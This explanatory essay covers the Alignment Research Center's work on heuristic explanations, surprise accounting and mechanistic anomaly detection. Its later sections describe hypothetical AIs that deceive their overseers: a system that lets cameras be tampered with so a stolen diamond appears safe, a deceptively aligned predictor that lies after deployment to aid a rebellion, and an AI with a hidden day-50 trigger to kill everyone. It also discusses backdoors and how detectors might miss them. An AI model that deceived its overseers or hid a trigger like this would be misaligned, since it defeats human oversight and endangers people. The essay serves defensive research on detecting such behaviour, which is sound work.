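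Occasional bad luck of this kind is tolerable, but deliberate selection of arguments is a much bigger problem. If exactly half of a thousand such signs are +1, their sum is 0. Someone who proves the values of only the 500 positive signs still moves the estimate from 0 to 500. Each proof is valid, but under the presumption of independence the estimator treats the other 500 signs as averaging zero. The 2022 paper includes examples in which cherry-picked arguments prevent the estimates from settling on a reasonable value in any finite time.

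This matters for neural networks because ARC expects to find explanations by optimisation, and no person would read them. An optimiser rewarded only for making a model look safe could do what the person with the 500 positive signs did, without anyone intending it.

The main open problem for Christiano and colleagues is to find an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones. They have no definition of "spurious", so they propose testing estimators on questions where a large revision would astonish experts, such as the number of twin primes below some huge limit. An estimator passes if the standard argument can be written formally so that, once the estimator has it, no further arguments move the estimate far from the accepted value. An estimator could pass by having the expected answers built in, so the test has to include questions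 that the estimator's designers have not seen.

Existing methods in number theory avoid this problem only because the people using them have good judgement. One standard method treats the primes as a random set of numbers with the right density. To get accurate answers, mathematicians then adjust the set to reflect known facts, such as that primes above 2 are odd. If they could impose any true property of the primes and treat them as otherwise random, they could reach any conclusion. The authors believed in 2022 that every fully precise estimator then available would accept spurious arguments.

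### Unpredictable errors

The 2024 paper explores a further requirement to guide the search, based on the principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from probability theory, where someone who already expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today.

Christiano and colleagues write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. Their first formal version of the principle is *iterated estimation*. If Π′ is a subset of Π, then

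G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In the twenty-digit example, the estimate starts at 90 and rises to 90.5 when the estimator receives the proof that the first digit is 5. Before it receives that proof, its best estimate of its next answer should be 90.

The second version, *error orthogonality*, brings in another quantity X. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both subsets of Π, then

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

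The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y given all the arguments in Π. The equation requires the estimator to treat this error as uncorrelated with its estimate of X from some of the same arguments. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y, so the estimate of Y would not have made full use of the arguments.

Both conditions are problematic because they concern an estimator's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognises expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returns the required answer, without making the estimator better at anything else. The conditions also give little help with designing an estimator, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own code, which is what the designers are trying to find.

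The paper therefore tries a condition called *accuracy*, which can be checked from outside the estimator. It applies to an estimator f, a distribution of mathematical expressions Y, and a *predictor* X, which is some easily computed feature of each expression. The estimator is X-accurate if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X over the distribution is zero. Equivalently, adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce its average squared error.

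For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The estimator 3c₂ ignores the first term, so its error is 2c₁. This error averages zero, so the estimator is accurate for the constant predictor X = 1, but not for the predictor c₁, which determines the error exactly.

Accuracy is much easier to work with than the first two conditions, but two case studies persuaded the researchers to reject it. The first was estimating the average product of many jointly normal variables. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard even for a small, simple collection of predictors, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems thought to have no efficient solution. They conjecture that computing any accurate estimator is also #P-hard. Approximate accuracy is achievable under some assumptions about the predictors,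 but they left the general case open.

The second case study was the permanent of a matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. If all the entries are positive, the permanent must be positive. An estimator fitted to three predictors by linear regression was guaranteed to be accurate for all three, but it sometimes gave a negative permanent for a matrix of positive numbers. A more natural estimator built from the same predictors avoided these impossible answers but was not accurate.

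The first result implies that accuracy takes too much computation to require, and the second shows that an accurate estimator can still fail a basic check. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed. They left open whether any formal version of the principle matches the intuition behind it.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* uses a different notion of explanation and needs no estimator, because it runs the network itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, introduced it in 2022, drawing partly on ARC's ideas about heuristic arguments. An explanation here is a hypothesis about which activations are interchangeable. To test it, researchers replace an activation with its value on a different input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then measure the network's performance. If the hypothesis is right, performance should fall very little.

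The first toy network shows how close this is to the presumption of independence. Suppose the hypothesis is that Y's relationship to X does not matter. Taking Y from a random input makes it independent of X, and the average output drops from 3 to 2, which is the product of the averages of X and Y. If the hypothesis is instead that Y matters only through the bit a that it shares with X, Y is taken from a random input with the same value of a, and the average stays at 3. Including the shared bit in the hypothesis corrects the estimate, as adding the covariance did before.

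Real hypotheses are more detailed and can include claims about individual paths from input to output. The method can test these claims by copying shared parts of the network so that each path gets its own replacement input. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Causal scrubbing has a large practical advantage for testing ideas about a trained network, since it uses the network's real activations and doesn't assume they follow a bell curve. But it gives up what ARC most wanted, because its results come from samples and can miss a rare backdoor. Selection is a problem here too, since a search over many hypotheses tends to find ones that score well because their mistakes happen to cancel, or because they leave out a component that was making the network perform worse.

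### Logic and statistics in one formalism

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, doubted the basic idea after a work trial of about three months at ARC. ARC wanted a single language for statistical estimates and logical proofs. Vaintrob thought these were separate things that happen to overlap in examples like the twin primes. Simple statistical models often work well, in mathematics as in nature, but that does not mean there is a theory uniting estimates and proofs. He compared the situation to DNA, which interests both chemists and information theorists but is not evidence for a combined theory of chemistry and information.

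Vaintrob also had a more technical objection. The claim that two parts of a circuit behave independently is itself a mathematical statement, which is true or false for that circuit and needs its own proof. If so, there is no general presumption of independence to add to logic. He sketched an argument that, under certain assumptions, any system combining logic with heuristic arguments would be ordinary logic, perhaps with extra axioms.

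ARC's answer rests on the *no-coincidence principle*, the belief that any behaviour too striking to be chance has a structural explanation. Christiano and colleagues credit this formulation to the mathematician Timothy Gowers and describe it as an important motivation for their work. ARC researchers had told Vaintrob about the principle during his stay, but he saw its relevance only later, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained it to him differently.

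The connection is clearest in a circuit with 20 input bits and five output bits that never outputs 00000. A random function would have to avoid that output on more than a million inputs, and the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^14,000, so there must be a reason. Perhaps the circuit always sets its last output bit to 1, which is a purely logical reason. Or perhaps the last bit depends on only three of the inputs. Three bits have eight combinations, so if the rule for that bit is otherwise random, it gives 1 for all eight with probability 1/256. This second explanation needs both a logical fact about the wiring and a statistical estimate for the rest. Listing all the possible reasons for such behaviour therefore requires both kinds of reasoning.

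Vaintrob accepted this and withdrew his claim that the project could not work. The example shows that explanations of circuits will mix proofs with estimates, but it does not fully answer his technical objection, because researchers might still have to justify each independence assumption separately for each type of circuit. Vaintrob compares the subject to the study of equations in whole numbers, which can encode any statement in logic but still has useful methods of its own. He still considers the twin primes a misleading introduction to the subject, and thinks ARC would make more progress by studying particular systems than by looking for universal rules.

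## Measuring an explanation in bits

Two heuristic explanations of the same behaviour can both be reasonable while one is better, whereas a proof is either valid or invalid. ARC scores heuristic explanations by how unsurprising they make the behaviour. Information theory measures surprise in *bits*. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads gives 1 bit, ten heads in a row give 10 bits, and an event that was certain to happen gives none.

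Surprise depends on what the observer knows. Christiano and colleagues use the example of a coin with a randomly chosen bias. Someone who doesn't know the bias gives heads a probability of 1/2, so heads carries 1 bit of surprise. For someone who knows the coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries only 0.15 bits. An explanation of a network similarly raises the probability that an observer would have given to the network's behaviour in advance.

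But anyone can make behaviour look inevitable by building an explanation around it afterwards. *Surprise accounting* therefore charges for the explanation too:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts everything that had to be true for the explanation to work but had no reason to be. The surprise given the explanation counts whatever still seems due to chance once the explanation is taken into account.

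ARC compares these two amounts to the length of a compact proof and the tightness of its bound. Length and tightness come in different units, so when one proof is shorter and another gives a tighter bound, neither is clearly the better explanation. ARC's two amounts are both in bits, so they can be added into a single number for an algorithm that searches for explanations to minimise.

### A circuit that is always TRUE

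ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips a value. The circuit's top and bottom halves each receive all eight inputs and combine them in pairs through four gates, then two, then one. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Any input to a gate may first pass through a NOT gate. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

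| Structure noticed so far | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE per input | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input, so each of the 256 results is worth 1 bit.

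The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying that it is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

Every wire in the top half of the circuit has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the NOT gates on these pairs follow a pattern. In each of the eight pairs where the inputs enter, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the seven pairs further in (four, then two, then the pair that enters the final gate), either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs had an even chance of fitting the pattern, so the pattern carries 15 bits of surprise.

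Because of this pattern, matching wires tend to carry opposite values. At the entrance they always do, so their correlation is −1 (correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1). When the values pass through a matching pair of gates, they stay opposite if one gate is an AND and the other an OR, but the correlation disappears on average if the gates are of the same type. Nobody has yet pointed out a pattern in the gate types, so both cases count as equally likely and the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. A bit that is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE has variance 1/4, so the covariance of the final gate's inputs is −0.125 × 0.25, or about −0.031. The final OR outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which now has probability 0.25 − 0.031 = 0.219. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.781, which leaves 91.17 bits.

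This step uses 15 bits to save 15.08, so the pattern barely helps by itself. It becomes useful when combined with the next pattern, which is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, and each takes 1 bit to describe. Together, the two patterns imply that matching wires carry opposite values throughout, because by De Morgan's laws NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B). The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half, and the OR of a statement and its opposite is always TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits. An algorithm that accepted only patterns that brought a clear improvement by themselves could have rejected the NOT pattern and missed this explanation.

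Only the 23-bit explanation is also a proof, because it rules out FALSE for every input. The earlier explanations make TRUE more likely, but a circuit with the same NOT gates and different AND and OR gates could sometimes output FALSE. A proof can also score badly. Running the circuit on all 256 inputs proves that it always outputs TRUE, but each result is still a separate unexplained coincidence, so the total remains 256 bits, all of them now in the explanation.

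### When to stop looking

Even when the total surprise is low, the explanation may be missing a pattern that nobody has noticed. To test for this, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, which can also be measured in bits. Picking one candidate out of 2^n takes n bits of selection. If the two amounts match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

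They do match for the circuit, which involves 45 two-way choices: the types of 15 gates, and whether each of 30 wires has a NOT. The designer made the 21 choices in the top half at random, then copied and negated that half to make the bottom one, which settled another 21 choices. Making the final gate an OR and treating its two input wires alike settled two more, so the selection comes to 21 + 2 = 23 bits. Someone who knew this and had found only the 107-bit explanation could tell that it was still missing about 84 bits of structure.

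Nobody designs a trained network choice by choice. Researchers try the test on a ten-weight network from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks trained on simple tasks. The network has to give the position of the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and it gets this wrong about once in 13,000 attempts. It compares scores for the two positions, and the difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but their values differ across six regions of the input plane.

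The researchers first rescale the neurons, which adds no bits because it would work for any network of this kind. They then check the signs of all ten weights and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size, which takes 14 bits. In four of the regions, they only need to know which coefficient is larger, which takes another 4 bits. The other two regions contain the inputs where the numbers are nearly equal, so the two coefficients there must be almost the same. They agree to within one part in 2^11, which takes 11 bits per region. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining.

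ARC defines *full understanding* as a total no larger than the selection behind the model, and thinks this network plausibly qualifies. The evidence is weaker than for the circuit, because nobody measured the selection separately. ARC reasons that training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, and their near-equality is also the largest part of the explanation. The only firm upper limit on the selection is the number of bits in the weights, which is 320 if each of the ten weights takes up 32 bits.

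The limit still rules out some accurate explanations. The number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth, so checking them one by one in a deep network would take far more bits than the weights contain. For a network with 32 weights, the researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid some of the checks, and they believe they more or less fully understand it. They have not reached that point with a network of 432 weights, where they worked out what five of the 16 neurons do but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

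### Lookup tables, hash functions and overfitted explanations

If a network has memorised facts, its explanation may be just a list of them. Suppose a network correctly answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Without an explanation, its answers carry 1,000 bits of surprise. A lookup table of the answers leaves the total unchanged, because it only moves the surprise from the behaviour to the explanation. If the answers follow no rule, training had to select all 1,000 of them, so the table passes the stopping test. ARC accepts a lookup table in such a case, but only if no other explanation has a lower total.

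If 900 of the 1,000 answers follow a rule, a better explanation states the rule and lists the 100 exceptions. Suppose it takes 20 bits to establish that the network applies the rule. Listing the exceptions takes about 464 more, because there are about 2^464 ways to choose 100 questions out of 1,000. The total is about 484 bits, less than half the bits the table needs. Surprise accounting can therefore give credit for a general rule and still treat the exceptions as memorised.

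A *cryptographic hash function* scrambles its input so that its output looks random. Suppose a circuit computes one bit of a hash from eight inputs and outputs TRUE for 131 of the 256 combinations. If the outputs were random, the count would fall between 120 and 136 about 71% of the time, so a count in that range is worth only half a bit. Nobody selected the function to produce such a count, and there is nothing more to explain. ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random, although doing so proves nothing about the circuit. The exact list of inputs that give TRUE would still be worth 256 bits, so the score depends on which behaviour is being explained.

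An explanation with enough adjustable parts can fit anything. Someone could perhaps tune an explanation with 300 yes-or-no settings to reproduce the outputs of any circuit with eight inputs, but at 300 bits it would score worse than no explanation. Real-valued parameters take more bits the more precisely they have to be set. In the ten-weight network, specifying a sign takes 1 bit, and specifying a match to one part in 2^11 takes 11.

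Counting an argument's length in bits also penalises cherry-picking, at least when the truth is known. For example, an argument might prove only the 500 positive signs out of a thousand that sum to 0. Without any argument, a sum of exactly 0 has a probability of about 2.5%, or 5.3 bits of surprise. The selective proofs take 500 bits, one for each sign. The sum can then be 0 only if all the other signs are −1, which adds another 500 bits. The total is 1,000 bits, so the selective argument scores far worse than no argument. But this calculation requires the true sum, and nobody knows the true frequency of a rare failure in a large model.

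### Description length and sophistication

Statisticians have long scored models in a similar way. Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best model minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data when encoded using the model. The *Bayesian information criterion* has the same two parts. For a model fitted to n data points, it is the sum of half of log₂ n bits for each parameter, which is 5 bits per parameter for 1,024 points, and the surprise of the data under the fitted model.

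These methods choose a model, whereas surprise accounting evaluates explanations of why a given network behaves as it does. If the data were the circuit's 256 outputs, minimum description length would choose the model "always TRUE", which describes the outputs perfectly but uses no information about the gates.

A closer relative applies description length to the network itself. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Writing out the circuit's choices takes 45 bits. Someone who knows the pattern needs to write out only the 22 choices it leaves open, plus a statement of the pattern, which adds negligible length for a large circuit. Ignoring that statement, the difference is 23 bits, the same as the total surprise. According to ARC, any strange property of a model similarly shows up as lower Kolmogorov complexity.

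A random string has about the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for its length, so Kolmogorov complexity does not separate structure from noise. *Sophistication* measures only the structure, by splitting a shortest or nearly shortest description into a program and its data and counting the length of the program. For a random string, the program is little more than "print the data", so sophistication is close to zero. For the circuit, the program would be "copy the top half, negate it and join the two with an OR", and the data would be the 22 open choices.

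ARC's best guess in 2026 is that ideas of this kind are the right way to tell an estimator about a network's structure. But neither quantity can be computed in general, because the shortest program might take any amount of time to run. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set, has a very short description, because the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. Using that description, however, would mean repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that a useful description might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

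*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that the most obvious way of adding a time limit to sophistication gives every string about the same small value. The ordinary definition requires a program that halts on all data. This excludes a general-purpose interpreter, which could otherwise serve as a tiny program while all the structure went into the data. An interpreter that stops when its time runs out always halts, so it meets the requirement. The paper's alternative, epiplexity, applies to distributions instead of single strings. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of the problem, and would regard continued failure on simple cases as a serious warning.

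### What remains undefined for a real network

The OR gate counted as 1 bit because ARC treated AND and OR as the only possible gates, each equally likely. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if all of them had been equally likely, the OR would have counted as 4 bits. Every score depends on a *reference class*, the set of possibilities and their probabilities. Trained networks have no agreed reference class. Networks with random weights are one candidate, but a different class would give different totals.

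The number of inputs also affects the result. The circuit's remaining surprise is a sum over all 256 inputs. Summing over every input is impossible for a language model. Summing over a sample is feasible, but the sample size can then determine which explanation has the lower total. With 32 inputs instead of 256, the OR gate alone would total 14.3 bits, while the complete explanation would still total 23. The complete explanation has the lower total only above 53 inputs.

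Calculating the surprise of a behaviour also requires a probability, but many estimators return only a point estimate. Suppose an explanation predicts an accuracy of 95% and the true figure is 95.3%. The difference is unsurprising if the estimate could be off by a percentage point, but very surprising if it is supposed to be exact to three decimal places.

An argument can also use fewer bits if some of its information is built into the estimator. If the argument has to list the pairs of neurons whose covariances matter, at 1 bit each, then tracking every pair among a thousand neurons takes about half a million bits. If the estimator has a switch that turns on every covariance, the argument needs only 1 bit for the same result. Counting computing time as well would remove this loophole, since the calculation takes equally long either way, but time is not measured in bits, so the measure would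 lose the advantage of a single unit.

For practical purposes, ARC now judges an estimate by its average squared error for a given amount of computing instead.

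## Mechanistic anomalies: a normal output for an unusual reason

ARC wanted its explanations to help detect *mechanistic anomalies*, inputs on which a network gives a normal-looking output through an unusual mechanism.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary AI security system that guards a diamond by operating a building's machinery. One part, the predictor, takes in the camera images and a possible plan, and predicts what the cameras will show if the system carries out the plan. People rate these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system chooses the plan with the best rating.

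Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video. That video shows the diamond in its place whether a plan stops a robber or lets the robber take the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find a plan that fools them all.

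To predict the false picture correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account, even though its output doesn't show it. In this loose sense, the predictor has latent knowledge of the tampering, which ARC wants it to report. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that the diamond stands for people who are alive and well.

The obvious approach is to train an extra output, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person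 watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts the two reporters in two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, so it is useless where people need help. Simple training questions can't rule out the simulator, and if people label some of them wrongly, training will favour it because it reproduces their mistakes.

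Mechanistic anomaly detection would not require training a reporter. Developers would collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera only because it is there, and find an explanation for the predictor's behaviour on them. For a new plan, they would check whether the diamond appears in the predicted video for the same reason.

### The definition

ARC states the general problem for any numerical measure f of a model's output. On a trusted set of inputs, D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

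In the vault, f could be 1 when the predicted video shows the diamond and 0 when it doesn't. For f to vary, D must include some cases where the diamond visibly disappears. If the diamond stays in half the cases, E[f] is 0.5, and a new plan for which f is 1 differs from the average by 0.5. On D, this difference always arises because the diamond is really there, but for the new plan it might arise because someone tampers with the cameras.

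The same output can have different sources. For example, let f = 2a + 2b + h, where a and b are fair bits and h is the output of a hidden unit, which is 0 throughout D but 2 when the input contains a trigger. E[f] on D is 2. The table shows how far each part moves f from that average.

| Input | From a | From b | From h | f | f − E[f] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1, no trigger | +1 | +1 | 0 | 4 | +2 |
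| a = 1, b = 0, trigger | +1 | −1 | +2 | 4 | +2 |
| a = 0, b = 0, trigger | −1 | −1 | +2 | 2 | 0 |

An output of 4 is normal, since it occurs on a quarter of the trusted inputs. In the second row, however, a and b cancel out and the whole difference comes from h, so this input is a mechanistic anomaly. In the third row, the output is exactly average, but only because a new contribution of +2 offsets an ordinary one of −2. A detector has to examine the contributions separately, because their total can be normal even when the input is anomalous.

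The split is easy here because f is a sum. If h multiplied the other terms, there would be no obvious way to divide the credit, and the mechanisms in real networks interact in far more complicated ways. An ARC researcher wrote in the organization's 2026 overview that nobody had yet turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. The definition therefore still depends on an informal notion of a reason, even though it looks precise.

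### Outliers, hidden backdoors and human understanding

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual measurements. Xu's example is a factory that doesn't know what a bad widget looks like but knows that the average one is good. It could reject any widget that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Applied to an AI, this method would flag strange inputs or outputs. A mechanistic anomaly, by contrast, is an outlier in how the model handles an input. ARC points out that a model could handle an innocent input abnormally, or a strange one in the normal way.

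The task also differs from searching a model for a backdoor. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, participants receive a model and must work out whether it contains a backdoor, or reconstruct an input that triggers it, without ever seeing an attack. A mechanistic anomaly detector receives the triggering input and only has to recognise it, which ARC expects to be radically easier. For the earlier toy network with one bad string among 1.07 billion, the detector would only have to detect that an unusual unit had become active when the string arrived, not find the string itself. ARC suggests making the task harder by requiring the defender to commit to a detector before an attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor.

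Interpretability could in principle solve the same problem by having people work out what the model is doing. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, argues that a detector could work without this understanding. He imagines a predictor that first computes one of three states: the diamond is safe, it is stolen but a screen shows a false picture, or it is visibly stolen. The predictor then turns the state into an image, which is the same for the first two states. Researchers who studied the predictor only on trusted inputs would learn which parts matter when the diamond is safe, but not what the other parts do. When a screen is present, those other parts affect the output, and the partial explanation no longer accounts for it.

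Jenner's main observation is that this test never uses the researchers' descriptions of the parts, only a record of which parts of the computation account for the output on trusted inputs. This makes the task easier, but an alarm then shows only that something unusual happened, not whether it was harmful. Practical results so far are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found no detector that was effective across all models and tasks.

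### A perfect replica

Suppose a robber takes the diamond between two frames of video and leaves an atom-for-atom copy, so the picture does not change. Normally the picture stays the same because the diamond's atoms are in a stable arrangement that small disturbances don't alter. The theft is an enormous disturbance, and the picture stays the same only because the robber designed the copy to match. ARC therefore counts the replica as an anomaly. If a robber could somehow keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, ARC thinks his action could plausibly be defined as not stealing it.

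This conclusion depends on how far back the explanation goes, which the definition doesn't specify. An explanation that covers only the path from the object to the camera would apply perfectly to the replica, because light reflects from it just as it did from the diamond. The replica is anomalous only if the explanation also covers why those atoms are there.

### The same answer by coincidence

A language model might write a story in which a character is asked the same question twice, in different words, and gives the same answer both times. Usually this happens because the model recognises that the two questions are the same. Occasionally it might miss this and give matching answers by chance. By the definition, the chance match is an anomaly if D contains only matches that came from recognition, even though it is harmless.

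However, it would be difficult to keep coincidences out of D. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the model fails to recognise the repetition in 10% of cases. Chance would produce a match in about half of those, so about 5 of every 95 matches in D would be coincidences. Coincidence would then be one of the usual reasons for a match. If the questions had thousands of possible answers, a chance match would be rare enough to look like a new reason. Whether a mechanism counts as anomalous therefore depends on how common it is in D, and the definition gives no threshold.

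Coincidences matter for safety because someone can arrange them. ARC proposes an experiment in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A *glider* is a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. In every trusted example, a single glider travels between two sensors, so the second detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first. An agent that can add gliders at the edge of the grid could send two, timed to produce the same sensor readings as one, just as tampered cameras show the same diamond.

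### Good behaviour that depends on the situation

*Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that a model with unintended goals behaves well in training because doing so serves those goals, then behaves differently when it can get away with it. ARC gives the example of a video predictor whose goal is to increase the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts accurately in training because its survival depends on it, then gives false predictions after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Testing its behaviour in training would reveal nothing wrong, which is a large part of the motivation for checking mechanisms instead.

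The two situations are hard to tell apart because the model uses the same parts of itself in both. ARC hopes to distinguish them by why the predictions vary, since the definition refers to variation. On D, the predictions vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. During the rebellion, they vary according to which answer is most useful to the rebels.

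Xu and Filan discuss a simpler case, an AI that checks every day whether it is day 50. It behaves well before then and kills everyone on day 50. Its developers train it only up to day 40. Xu argues that any good explanation of its behaviour in training must include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies. A detector could raise the alarm without anyone knowing what the AI would do next. The hidden unit h in the toy formula is similar, because it contributes nothing to the variation on D.

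Many harmless facts are also constant in training. If every date in the training data is before 2023, a date in 2024 is as new to the model as day 50, and Xu concedes that flagging every such change could produce too many alarms. A detector could also raise too few. Filan objects that, described in general enough terms, the AI is always doing the same thing, which is waiting for a chance to take over. Jenner raises a similar concern and concludes that not every explanation is adequate. An adequate one would also have to cover why the model treats a particular output as good for its goals, and he hopes this would have to mention whether the model expects a takeover to succeed. Detecting the deception therefore requires a more detailed explanation than "it pursues its goals", but nobody has defined how detailed it must be.

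### A familiar skill in a new situation

Suppose a model has learned to add and receives two numbers larger than any in its training data. If it adds them with the same algorithm, Xu would not count this as an anomaly. He takes the same view of an AI journalist that covers its first coup by describing what its cameras show, as it always has. If it instead starts to invent events, it has switched to a new mechanism.

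Filan finds this much less clear for an AI in charge of an army facing the coup, because the AI would have to think about problems it had never met. Xu accepts the objection and restates it with a meteor heading for Earth. People would want the AI to find a new way to deflect the meteor, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion. Both responses are new, so a detector that flags everything new can't tell them apart. ARC describes the same problem in the vault example. If D contains no attempted robberies, a clever defence that stops a robber could look as suspicious as tampering with the cameras.

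Xu is more willing to accept false alarms when new inputs come from the same distribution as D. If a mechanism never operated in a million trusted examples, it probably operates on no more than about one in a million new inputs. People could inspect each alarm and approve the harmless mechanisms. But this estimate applies to each mechanism separately, and many rare mechanisms together can cause frequent alarms. If a million different mechanisms each accounted for one input in a million, about 37% of them would be absent from a million trusted examples, and the detector would flag about 37% of new inputs.

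For situations unlike those in D, Xu proposes applying the test to only part of the causal explanation. The diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but may be in the vault "for any reason". In Filan's example, the devil appears and will leave the diamond alone only if the AI beats him at chess. Xu admits that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building a wall against robbers, but he doesn't want the detector to flag it as long as the cameras show the diamond because it is there.

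This restriction allows new kinds of defence, but it makes the perfect replica harder to catch. If the detector ignores how the object got into the vault, the replica appears on camera in the normal way. The detector would need to ignore how the diamond was defended but still check whether it is the same diamond. Xu concedes that he doesn't really know what he means by a mechanism, and that the distinction between "normal reason" and "any reason" might make no sense.

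### Mechanisms that might be impossible to tell apart

Even a clear difference between two mechanisms might be too hard to compute. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, a program picks a smaller number a at random, divides aⁿ by n and checks whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes whatever value of a the program picks, and so do a few non-primes called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

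Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the test for different reasons, but the result does not distinguish them. Someone using the test to search for a prime with an additional rare property could find a Carmichael number instead. A predictor might similarly forecast a reassuring camera image when there is no efficient way to extract from the predictor whether the scene was real. The predictor would then contain no usable knowledge of the answer, and neither a reporter nor an interpretability researcher could recover it.

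Mathematicians have efficient tests that distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, so this is not a counterexample to ARC's plan. But they had the Fermat test for many years before they found the better ones, and there is no obvious way to derive the better tests from it automatically. ARC knew of no clear case where two distinct mechanisms could not be distinguished efficiently. Even so, the essay gives only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

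## Using an explanation to detect anomalies

To turn an explanation into a detector, ARC needs a way to identify which parts of the explanation account for the model's output on a new input. The detector raises an alarm if the output depends on parts that hardly matter on the trusted set, D.

### Leaving out rare reasons

An explanation of a large model would contain many reasons for the same behaviour. ARC imagines a predictor with a thousand rules of thumb for why an image stays the same over time. In the simplest case, only one reason operates on each input, so each reason accounts for a share of the inputs on which the diamond appears safe. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it, a defence stops a thief, or someone tampers with the cameras. Tampering may account for a small share even if D contains no examples of it, because it could have some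 probability under the distribution that D came from.

Developers can't just delete the tampering part, because the parts have no labels and people may be unable to read them. But developers who have prepared D carefully may be confident that all the bad reasons together account for less than some small fraction of the behaviour, which ARC calls ε.

1. Find an explanation of the model's behaviour on D.
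2. Choose an ε larger than the share of that behaviour that could be due to bad reasons.
3. Consider every *sub-explanation*, which keeps some of the explanation's mechanisms and leaves out others. A sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D.
4. For a new input, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the model's behaviour. If it fails to account for the output, flag the input.

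The full collection of good reasons is always plausibly good, since the bad ones have a share below ε. The developers can't tell which plausibly good sub-explanation is that collection, so the detector flags an output unless every one of them accounts for it. It therefore flags tampering, because the collection of good reasons doesn't account for it.

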